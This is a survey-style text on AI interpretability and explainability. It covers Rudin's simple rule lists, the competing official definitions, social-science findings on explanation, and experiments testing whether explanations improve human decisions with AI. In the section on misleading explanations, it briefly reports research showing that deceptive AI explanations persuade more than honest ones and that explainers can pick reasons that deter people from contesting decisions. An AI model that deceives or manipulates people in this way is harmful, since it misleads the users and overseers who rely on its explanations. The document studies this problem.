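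Her alternative for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years is a list of three rules:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS learned it from records in Broward County, Florida, by minimizing

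share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a list of three rules that misclassifies 35% of people would score 0.38, while a list of ten rules that misclassifies 31% would score 0.41, so CORELS would choose the shorter list. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem in general, but CORELS took less than a minute to find it for the Florida data.

The list and COMPAS had similar error rates on those data, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, at least 73% of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake. Anyone can also see that the list uses age and sex, and can object to that.

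The comparison shows that courts gained no accuracy from a secret system, but it doesn't show that simple models match complicated learned ones, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that people could probably read it if the company published it. For better evidence, she cites two studies, one of which she co-wrote, to show that standard and interpretable learning methods predict recidivism about equally well. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an interpretable model instead. It won a prize, and the black boxes were no more accurate.

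Rudin suggests that such models often exist because many different models usually fit a limited set of records about equally well. If enough models fit, at least one of them is probably simple.

### Where no simple model will do

These examples all involve tables of meaningful features. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen, in *Justifiability and AI*, praise simple models where people can develop them but say this is difficult for text and images. Rudin agrees that a short list of pixels would explain nothing. She points instead to networks with an added layer that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. So far, these networks have been about as accurate as the originals without the added layer.

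These networks are only partly readable. A person can see which sparrow's head the network matched, but a deep network still calculates the similarity. Nobody has built a fully readable model that writes as well as a large language model.

This is consistent with Rudin's view. She rejects the implication of DARPA's chart that greater accuracy always requires a less interpretable model, but allows that some tasks might need a black box. It is reasonable to expect a bank to try a readable model first for loan applications. For tasks such as translation, refusing to use black boxes would mean accepting much worse results. Lipton raises a similar concern about medicine, where insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust could delay better care.

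The model's accuracy is not the only thing that matters, though, because people often have information that the model lacks. COMPAS doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the model were readable, they could see at once that the seriousness of the crime was left out.

Post-hoc explanations can also be useful when they are imperfect. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends them for scientific research while acknowledging their known limits. A scientist can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it in an experiment, whereas an explanation given to a defendant may never be tested. Rudin herself writes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the flaw in a network that used the word "portable" on X-rays, which revealed the type of machine rather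 than anything about the patient.

### Separate tests for faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. But they want researchers to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, because a test of one can give the wrong result for the other.

The wolf classifier from the LIME experiment relied on snow, but people asked to mark the important part of each photograph would mark the wolf. Judged against their marks, an explanation that correctly highlighted the snow would score worse than one that wrongly highlighted the wolf. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to keep human ratings and human-made reference answers out of tests of faithfulness. They also exclude users' success at a task, since an explanation can help people without describing the model. These measures are still useful for other purposes.

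Tests that don't involve people have problems too. Jacovi and Goldberg note that counting how often an explanation reproduces the model's decisions assumes that two models with the same outputs reason in the same way. Rudin argues, using COMPAS as an example, that they may not. Another common test checks whether similar cases with similar outputs get similar explanations. A method that fails this test is suspect, but passing proves little unless researchers check a huge number of cases.

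### Is interpretability the right goal?

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the word "interpretability" is too vague to guide anyone and that people usually want something else, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that a system does not discriminate. If they treat interpretability as the problem, they may overlook other ways to get what they want. A bank worried about discrimination, for example, can compare approval rates for similar applicants from different groups without examining the model's inner workings.

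Krishnan also thinks that an account of what caused an output may not justify it. *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri's (2021) summary of her paper, quotes her comparison with a person who is asked for the reasons behind an answer and describes their neurons firing. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, ties the problem of opacity in medicine to the practical purposes of making sure that a model works in new settings and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

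Direct tests are often the better choice, but they find only the problems that someone thought to test for. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the records, those patients did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed that treatment, patients with asthma would have received less of it. More records of the same kind would have confirmed the pattern, but a doctor who could read the model would probably have questioned it. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept.

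### Official definitions

Standards bodies have tried to define the terms. The US standards institute, NIST (2021), argued in an April report that interpretability and explainability are separate requirements. It defined both words in an October draft, then gave them different meanings in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework it is now revising.

*Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as the umbrella term. Finzel (2025), in *Toward trustworthy AI with integrative explainable AI frameworks*, distinguishes between the terms, much as Rudin does.

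| | Interpretable | Explainable | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2021 draft | People can use the output to make a meaningful decision | People can easily understand how the model operates | The output is enough to check compliance |
| NIST, 2023 | People can tell why the system made a decision and what it means for them | People can tell how the system made the decision | People can find out what happened in the system |
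| ISO/IEC, 2025 | Included under "explainable" | A given audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behavior | The right people receive appropriate information about the system (from a draft) |
| Finzel, 2025 | The model and its outputs are clear in themselves | Someone can provide explanations for a black box's decisions | People have access to the internal decision-making |

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not define any of these words in its list of definitions. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 50, transparency includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, which a chatbot can do without explaining any of its answers.

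Under a March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC document, an explanation can express either a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a "justification", which would be enough to reach the decision whether or not the system used it. By that definition, Wick and Thompson's reconstructed arguments are explanations. Savulescu and colleagues want explanations to give the reasons that led to a decision, and argue that post-hoc methods supply, at most, reasons that would support it. A company that gave only a justification might satisfy the draft's definition but not the CJEU, which requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied".

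Researchers in mechanistic interpretability call their work "interpretability", while Finzel places it under explainability, as "mechanistic explainability". Rudin would not call the networks they study interpretable, and under the ISO/IEC draft their findings would count as post-hoc explanations. But when they find a feature inside a language model that corresponds to sports, they give a meaning to one of the model's parts, which fits Lipton's decomposability, a form of transparency. Lipton had warned that his division between transparency and post-hoc explanation was not absolute.

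### Which disagreements affect what gets built

The dispute over whether to call this work interpretability or explainability is about words, as is much of the difference between NIST and ISO/IEC, since developers could swap the labels without changing their software.

In her dispute with defenders of black boxes, Rudin suggests banning them for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Under either rule, a bank would have to build and test an interpretable model before relying on a black box.

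The choice between faithfulness and plausibility also affects design. A text generator trained on old refusal letters will do if new ones only have to sound reasonable, but faithful letters require a method that draws on the lending model itself and a way to test the result. Krishnan's objection affects how the bank spends its money, since comparing approval rates across groups may reveal more discrimination than another explanation tool would. The pneumonia model is a reason to also pay someone to examine the lending model.

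## What did social scientists say explanations should be like?

Philosophers and psychologists had studied explanation for decades before the first saliency maps, but few AI researchers drew on their work. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) warned that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves instead of for the people who would use them. They took the argument from Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, which blames bad software design on programmers who design for themselves. They thought the experts who understand a model best are poor judges of which explanation will help everyone else.

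To test this, they reviewed a reading list of 23 papers that researchers had suggested for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They set one aside because it was a survey of psychology, and judged 17 of the others to be on topic. Eleven of the 17 cited no experimental research on how people explain things, four cited some, and one, a survey, built on it. They could not classify the last paper because they could not find one of its references. Only four of the 14 papers that presented a method evaluated it with data on human behavior.

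Miller and colleagues called their survey a "light scan", and it covers a single reading list. Counting references is also an indirect measure. The LIME paper scored zero for its use of social science, although Ribeiro and colleagues had learned what users needed from their own experiments. The survey shows that explainable AI research rarely drew on social science, but it doesn't show that the resulting explanations were bad.

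### Four findings about how people explain

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The review, published in a journal in 2019, has four main findings.

Explanations are contrastive. When people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened rather than something else. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about model interpretability) called the event the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would have been an equally good reason to do that.

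People also explain selectively, usually mentioning only one or two of an event's countless causes. The psychologists Hilton and Slugoski argued that people pick the abnormal ones. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen in the air, but faulty seals are a better explanation because every shuttle launches in air with oxygen and most have sound seals. The choice also depends on whose perspective people take. Kahneman and Tversky had participants read about a Mr. Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car, and complete a sentence beginning "if only". Participants who imagined themselves as Jones's relatives tended to change whatever was unusual about his trip, such as his route, while those who imagined themselves as the teenager's relatives more often changed something the teenager had done.

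The third finding is that explanations are social. Hilton treated an explanation as part of a conversation, subject to the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice had proposed for cooperative talk: say what you believe, say as much as the listener needs, keep to the point and be clear. In one experiment, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone at school, and explained the assault to another person. They talked about the circumstances of the fight if they thought the listener already knew about George, and about George if they thought the listener already knew about the fight.

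Breaking these rules can do harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week. Adding irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme, but this effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts had been picked at random. Participants had apparently assumed that anything they were told must matter, and a user who sees a chart of 20 feature scores may assume the same.

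Finally, people want causes more than probabilities. Miller gives the example of a student who asks why she got 50% on an exam. Hearing that most students got about 50% won't satisfy her. She would rather know why most students did badly or, better still, what she herself got wrong.

### Why a fly and not a beetle?

Lipton made the idea of contrast precise with his difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one has to cite a cause of P where no corresponding event happened that would have caused Q. Miller's imaginary program that identifies small creatures in photographs helps show how the condition works.

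| | Legs | Eyes | Wings | Stinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | 8 | 0 | no |
| Beetle | 6 | 2 | 2 | no |
| Bee | 6 | 5 | 4 | yes |
| Fly | 6 | 5 | 2 | no |

Suppose the program counts six legs, five eyes, two wings and no stinger, and classifies the creature as a fly. A user who expected a beetle needs to hear only that the creature has five eyes, while a beetle has two. Everything else in the table fits both insects. For a user who expected a bee, the eyes are irrelevant, and the explanation is that the creature has two wings instead of four and no stinger. A feature attribution would give both users the same list of scores, perhaps with the six legs near the top, even though flies, beetles and bees all have six legs.

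The condition also requires the cause given to be real. If the program had learned that photographs of flies often show a kitchen in the background, the answer about eyes would satisfy the user but be false.

A counterfactual explanation answers a slightly different question, namely what would have to change for the program to output "beetle". When there are only two possible outputs, such as approving or refusing a loan, the two kinds of explanation are nearly the same.

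Lipton thought that contrastive questions were often easier to answer than plain ones, because the explainer doesn't have to know every cause. But people seldom say what the foil is, so a program has to ask or guess. Miller suggests using the normal case as the default. Some philosophers doubt that every "why" has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people ask contrastive questions mainly when something surprises them, and that people who are merely curious want to know how something came about. In the experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, participants understood the system better after "why" explanations than after "why not" ones, which is another reason for caution about contrastive explanations.

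### Approximate models and everyday explanations

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, used Miller's findings to argue that most methods in the field did not produce explanations in the everyday sense. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a small part of a complicated one. They compared such simple models to Newton's physics, which is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can use Newton's physics safely because they know where it fails, but an applicant who receives a LIME score for income cannot tell how large a change in income the score applies to.

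A single score for a feature's importance can also misdescribe how evidence works, because it can't reflect different reactions to different values of that feature. Someone who thinks a six-legged, four-winged creature is a bee will probably not change their mind if told it has three wings, since it may have lost one, but they may decide it is a fly if told it has two.

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommended contrastive explanations that people could question and dispute. They had a stake in this because they had proposed counterfactual explanations the year before. A counterfactual needs no approximation, but it describes only one alternative. Someone who knows an approximate model's limits can use it to answer many "what if" questions. Their argument against approximate models is therefore stronger when the models are given to the public than when developers use them to find faults.

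### Reasons that satisfy without informing

There is also evidence from psychology that people are poor judges of whether an explanation has taught them anything. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand complex things better than they do. Their participants rated how well they understood devices such as zippers, tried to write out how each one worked, and then gave themselves lower ratings. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), Mueller, Veinott and colleagues warn that more explanatory material may make an AI system seem more trustworthy without helping anyone understand it better.

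A reason may persuade people even if it has no content. In 1978 Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone approach people at a copying machine and ask to go first. The table shows how many agreed.

| Size of the request | No reason | "Because I have to make copies" | "Because I'm in a rush" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The middle column shows the effect of an empty reason, since everyone at a copying machine has to make copies. The empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favor was small, but made no difference when the favor was large. Valerie Folkes partly replicated the experiment in 1985 and questioned whether people were ignoring what they heard. The result is better evidence about trivial requests than about medical advice or loans.

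Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations from an AI in 2019. Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations with real explanations, empty ones or none. The empty explanations led to about as much trust as the real ones. But with only about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

### When a good explanation supports a wrong answer

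If people like short explanations that fit what they already believe, a system built to please them may convince them when it is wrong. Miller reviews evidence of this. Tania Lombrozo told participants about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. Many chose the single disease even when the figures they were given made the combination more likely. In an invented case, one disease affects 1 person in 1,000, while two others each affect 1 in 20 and are independent, so 1 person in 400 has both. The pair is two and a half times as likely, but the single disease is the simpler explanation. A program that chose explanations to suit this preference would sometimes cite one cause for an output that had two.

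Selecting abnormal causes has a similar drawback. Suppose a bank's model lowers the score of everyone from a certain neighborhood, and most of the bank's applicants live there. For those applicants, the address is like the oxygen in the Challenger example, a normal condition that people leave out of explanations. The bank would write to each of them about an unusual debt or a missed payment, and an auditor who read every letter might never learn that the address mattered.

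Miller accepts some of this risk, suggesting that if the aim is to create trust, simplicity and fit with existing beliefs might matter as much as likelihood, or even more. In Miller's view, a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if it gets people to act "in some positive way". The system's owner would presumably decide what counts as positive. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer can choose reasons that discourage people from contesting a decision.

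Other research suggests that the danger is real. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites studies in which plausible advice led people to trust incorrect information, especially when they knew little about the subject. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) also reports that such systems can strengthen belief in misinformation.

Defenders of the social-science approach reply, among other things, that it never licensed false explanations. Grice's rules forbid saying what one believes to be false, and Miller treats truth as necessary for a good explanation, though not sufficient. The philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory is stricter. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) describes explaining, in his theory, as trying to produce understanding by giving a correct answer to a question, so "because I have to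 make copies" would hardly qualify. These requirements rule out invented causes, but the bank's letters in the example above could all be true.

Complete explanations aren't a safe alternative to selective ones, since irrelevant detail misled Tetlock and Boettger's participants. A better alternative is dialogue. An applicant who can ask whether their address mattered doesn't have to rely on the bank to choose which causes to mention. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed that the explainer should also test the listener's understanding with new questions that can't be answered by repeating the explanation. This would expose an illusion of explanatory depth, much as Rozenblit and Keil's writing task did.

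### Recent tests of contrast and conversation

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, an agent that wants coffee fetches its staff card to use the office kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out. If someone asks why the agent took its own card rather than a colleague's, two parts are enough: its own card was available, and it prefers to use it.

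In an experiment, 104 people read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Median trust in the robot was 3.5 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and the result for the drone was similar. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. When participants compared the two kinds directly, they preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios, preferred full ones in two, and had no clear preference in the other two.

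A badly chosen foil may account for one of the preferences for full explanations. The robot explained why it had turned a pancake with a spatula rather than tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Both systems also behaved sensibly throughout, so the experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations would raise trust in a system that makes mistakes.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, found a way to choose the foil without asking the user. They trained one model on an expert's exercise recommendations for fictional people and another on the choices of ordinary people. If the first model recommends running for someone who wants to lose weight, and the second predicts that most people would pick pilates, the program finds where the two exercises differ.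 A language model then writes the explanation that running, unlike pilates, is cardio exercise, which helps with weight loss.

In their experiment, 628 people chose exercises on their own, then with the AI's help or without it, and then on their own again. The AI was right about 71% of the time. People who had seen contrastive explanations did better on the final unaided questions than people who had seen ordinary ones, and their decisions while using the AI were no less accurate. This is evidence that the explanations helped people learn and didn't merely please them, although the test came immediately afterwards. Predicted foils seemed to teach people more than random ones, but the difference was only marginally significant.

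Conversation has had less success. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some received only the advice. Others could look up explanations on a dashboard, choose questions in a scripted chat, or talk freely with a language model that had access to the same explanation methods. (A fifth group used a variant of the scripted chat, with similar results.)

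| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Switched to right advice after an initial mistake | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the advice was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |

The differences in correct decisions were not statistically significant. Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more often, and people who had been right at first became much more likely to switch to a wrong answer. The language model, which offered the most natural conversation, had the worst result in the last row. He and colleagues suspect that an illusion of explanatory depth was responsible. They did not test this directly, but it would fit their finding that people who talked with the language model were worse than the other groups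 given explanations at identifying the features that most influenced the AI.

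## Why did researchers stop trusting proxy tests of explanations?

Testing whether explanations improve real decisions takes time, money and often experts who are hard to recruit. Most researchers therefore test something easier and assume the result applies to real decisions. In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the possible tests into three levels.

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
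| Application-grounded | The intended users, doing the real task or part of it | Students use a program that gives homework hints, and researchers compare their later test scores |
| Human-grounded | Usually members of the public, doing a simplified task | People see two explanations and pick the better one |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Researchers show that a new method produces models with fewer features |

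Proxy tests are informative only if they predict the results of tests on real tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim treated whether they do as an open problem and suggested a way to study it. Researchers would fill in a huge table, with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, and then look for what the successful combinations had in common. But each cell would need an experiment on a real application, which researchers were using proxy tests to avoid. Between 2018 and 2020, three groups ran smaller experiments to test parts of the assumption that proxy tests predict real results, and the findings were discouraging.

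### Ratings and predictions

The most common measures are ratings. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviewed 77 user studies, of which 46 measured trust in the system, 31 understanding of it, 22 satisfaction with the explanation and 20 performance on a task. The figures for trust and understanding are probably too high, because the reviewers had searched for abstracts with words such as "trust" and "understandable".

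Ratings partly predict behavior. In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied more on an AI also followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), but their ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output. This seems more objective because each prediction is either right or wrong, but participants can score well without understanding the model. A LIME explanation usually includes the model's predicted probability, so participants can read off the answer. If the model is usually right, they can also score well by working out the true answer and ignoring the model.

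In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed two tests without these flaws. In the first, students studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. The model was wrong in half the cases. In the second test, students saw a case and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of the case. Across both tests, 32 undergraduates gave 2,166 answers about two models, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000.

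The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added to the students' accuracy, with both tests combined. Before the explanations, accuracy was about 63% for reviews and 71% for income.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| A rule that is usually enough to produce the same output | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| A similar known case | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| A series of edits that reverses the output | −1.9 | +5.3 |
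| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on income was statistically significant. Showing similar cases also helped in the second test, by 9.5 points. Most margins of error were around 9 or 10 points, so the experiment could have missed useful improvements. With so many comparisons, one of the significant results could also be due to chance.

The students also gave the combined version some of the highest ratings, although it did not clearly help them. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that an explanation's rating predicted whether a student would answer correctly. A researcher could therefore reach different conclusions from the ratings and from the students' answers, and would still need to check whether either one predicted better decisions.

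### The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people who can predict a model's output also use the model better. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The simplest model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

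Some participants saw this formula, and others saw only its predictions. Two more groups used a model with eight features, one with the formula visible and one with it hidden. Everyone saw the same facts about the apartments, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions almost always matched.

For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Most of the apartments were ordinary, but one had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula predicts a price of $1,516,000 for it, $700,000 more than for the same apartment with one bathroom. A participant who noticed the odd layout should have given an estimate well below the model's.

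In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output much better than the other groups did, by about 0.9 standard deviations (calculated from the published test statistics). But they followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its formula hidden, although participants would have done better on average by copying the model. People who could see a formula also stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment.

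The other experiments tested possible reasons for this last result. The table gives its size in standard deviations, calculated in the same way.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | How a visible formula affected corrections of the inflated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Smaller corrections (0.2) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high, closer to typical US prices | Smaller corrections (0.3) |
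| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller corrections without the warning (0.4), no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout, which would explain why a warning removed the effect. The proxy task may also have contributed. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula accurately guessed the model's inflated price, and may have started from those guesses when making their own estimates. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing.

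The experiments covered one kind of model and one task, and the participants were not property experts. They don't show that readable models are useless. The researchers came up with the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and noticing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. Someone checking a model before it goes into use can look for such flaws, even if someone using it to price one apartment after another may not.

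### The same explanations in two tasks

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task directly with a decision task. Both tasks used 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. It explained its answers for half the meals by showing four photographs of meals it identified as similar, and for the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognized.

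In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the meals for themselves. Sixty-five of these people had the AI's answers and explanations, 19 had only its answers, and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
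| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

The proxy task missed the most important difference between the photographs and the ingredient lists. People predicted the AI's answers equally well with either explanation, but when they made their own decisions, the ingredient lists led them to overrely on the AI more and catch fewer of its mistakes. People in the decision task still trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. In the proxy task, people preferred the photographs.

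A designer who followed the preferences from the proxy task would have chosen the photographs, which were better for catching mistakes. But this was luck, since those preferences did not carry over to the decision task. Buçinca and her colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The researchers think the tasks gave different results because people who have to predict an AI's answer must study its explanation, while people making their own decisions can ignore it. In a follow-up, 11 people thought aloud while doing the decision task, and eight preferred the photographs, as participants in the proxy task had. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, but 11 people are too few to be sure.

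The decision task gave some evidence that explanations help. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answers, and 74% with its answers and explanations. But the AI alone was right 75% of the time, so there was no complementary performance, in which people and an AI together do better than either alone.

### Correct switching and correct holding out

Splitting accuracy by whether the AI was right, as in the table above, still counts cases where the AI only confirmed what the person already thought. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave these cases out. They ask for a decision before and after the advice, and calculate two rates:

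- **Correct switching:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share where the person ended up right.
- **Correct holding out:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share where the person stayed right.

Suppose two loan officers each judge 100 applications with an AI that is right about 80 of them. Neither officer changes a decision when the AI agrees with it.

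| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, officer right at first | 60 | 40 |
| AI right, officer wrong at first | 20, of which 10 switched | 40, of which 30 switched |
| AI wrong, officer right at first | 10, of which 10 held out | 20, of which 10 held out |
| AI wrong, officer wrong at first | 10 | 0 |
| Right advice accepted | 70 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
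| Correct switching | 10/20 = 50% | 30/40 = 75% |
| Correct holding out | 10/10 = 100% | 10/20 = 50% |

Both officers get 80 applications right and accept the same amounts of right and wrong advice, so researchers who count only these totals can't tell them apart. But B gave up ten correct decisions because of the AI, and A gave up none. A would benefit more from an explanation that helped people recognize good advice, while B needs help recognizing bad advice.

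In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people correctly switched to the AI's answer more often with explanations that included examples than with feature scores, but they correctly kept their own answer less often than with no explanation. Examples had seemed to help people resist mistakes in the meal experiment, but that experiment compared them with ingredient lists. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the gain did not come from catching more of the AI's mistakes.

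For numerical estimates, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first values an apartment at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues used this measure in their third experiment and found no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one.

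All these measures require people to make a first decision, and asking for one may change how they behave. In that third experiment, where people estimated prices before seeing the model, a visible formula no longer made their corrections smaller. Schemmer and colleagues also point out that people can learn to spot an AI's mistakes only if the mistakes follow some pattern. If the mistakes are random, the best policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a further difficulty with language models. Most reliance studies used AI systems that gave a single label, which people could accept or reject, whereas a person may use only part of a language model's long written answer.

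### How many papers test explanations with people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) tested explanations with people.

This is probably an undercount, because the search terms did not include "user study", and a paper can report an experiment without mentioning it in the abstract. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten papers with user studies, the share would be only 7%. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites an earlier survey that found user studies in 22% of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020. The true share may well be closer to 22%, which would still leave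 most papers without any test on people.

Many existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some tests were little more than a yes-or-no question about whether an explanation was "explainable". In Kim and colleagues' review, about half the papers tested the intended users on a real task. The studies with expert users averaged 24 participants, compared with 165 in studies of people who would never use the system.

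### Why keep tests without people?

Ratings and decision experiments cannot replace tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Researchers can test this without human subjects, for example by randomizing a network's weights and checking whether its heat maps change.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also thought that tests without people made sense when a method was at an early stage, when an experiment on people would be unethical, or when earlier experiments had shown that people could understand the kind of model being tested. A hospital should not use its doctors' time to test a method that a computer could quickly rule out.

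The formal tests need improvement too. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) cites a review that found nearly a hundred measures, some of which shared a name but calculated different things. *Position*, a 2026 paper calling for firmer foundations in the field, used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainable AI. It found that 77% proposed new methods, while only 11% formally defined any goal that an explanation should meet.

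Forward simulation is still a fair test when people actually need to predict a model's output, for example when field workers have to apply a simple rule from memory. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that realistic experiments for other purposes are expensive enough to slow research down. They want cheaper tests whose results predict how people will perform with a system in real use, a link that Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked researchers to establish.

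## Do explanations help people make better decisions with AI?

From about 2018, researchers ran larger experiments in which people made decisions using an AI's advice, with or without explanations. Explanations usually did not make decisions more accurate than advice alone did, and in several experiments they made people follow wrong advice more often. Explanations most clearly improved accuracy in tasks where they made the advice quick to check.

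### When the AI is much better than the person

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The real reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers made up the fake ones. A simple model that added up weights for the words in a review classified about 87% of the reviews correctly. In each version of the experiment, 80 people recruited online judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

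| What people saw with the review | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews, one real and one fake | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heat map of the ten most important words | 72.5% |
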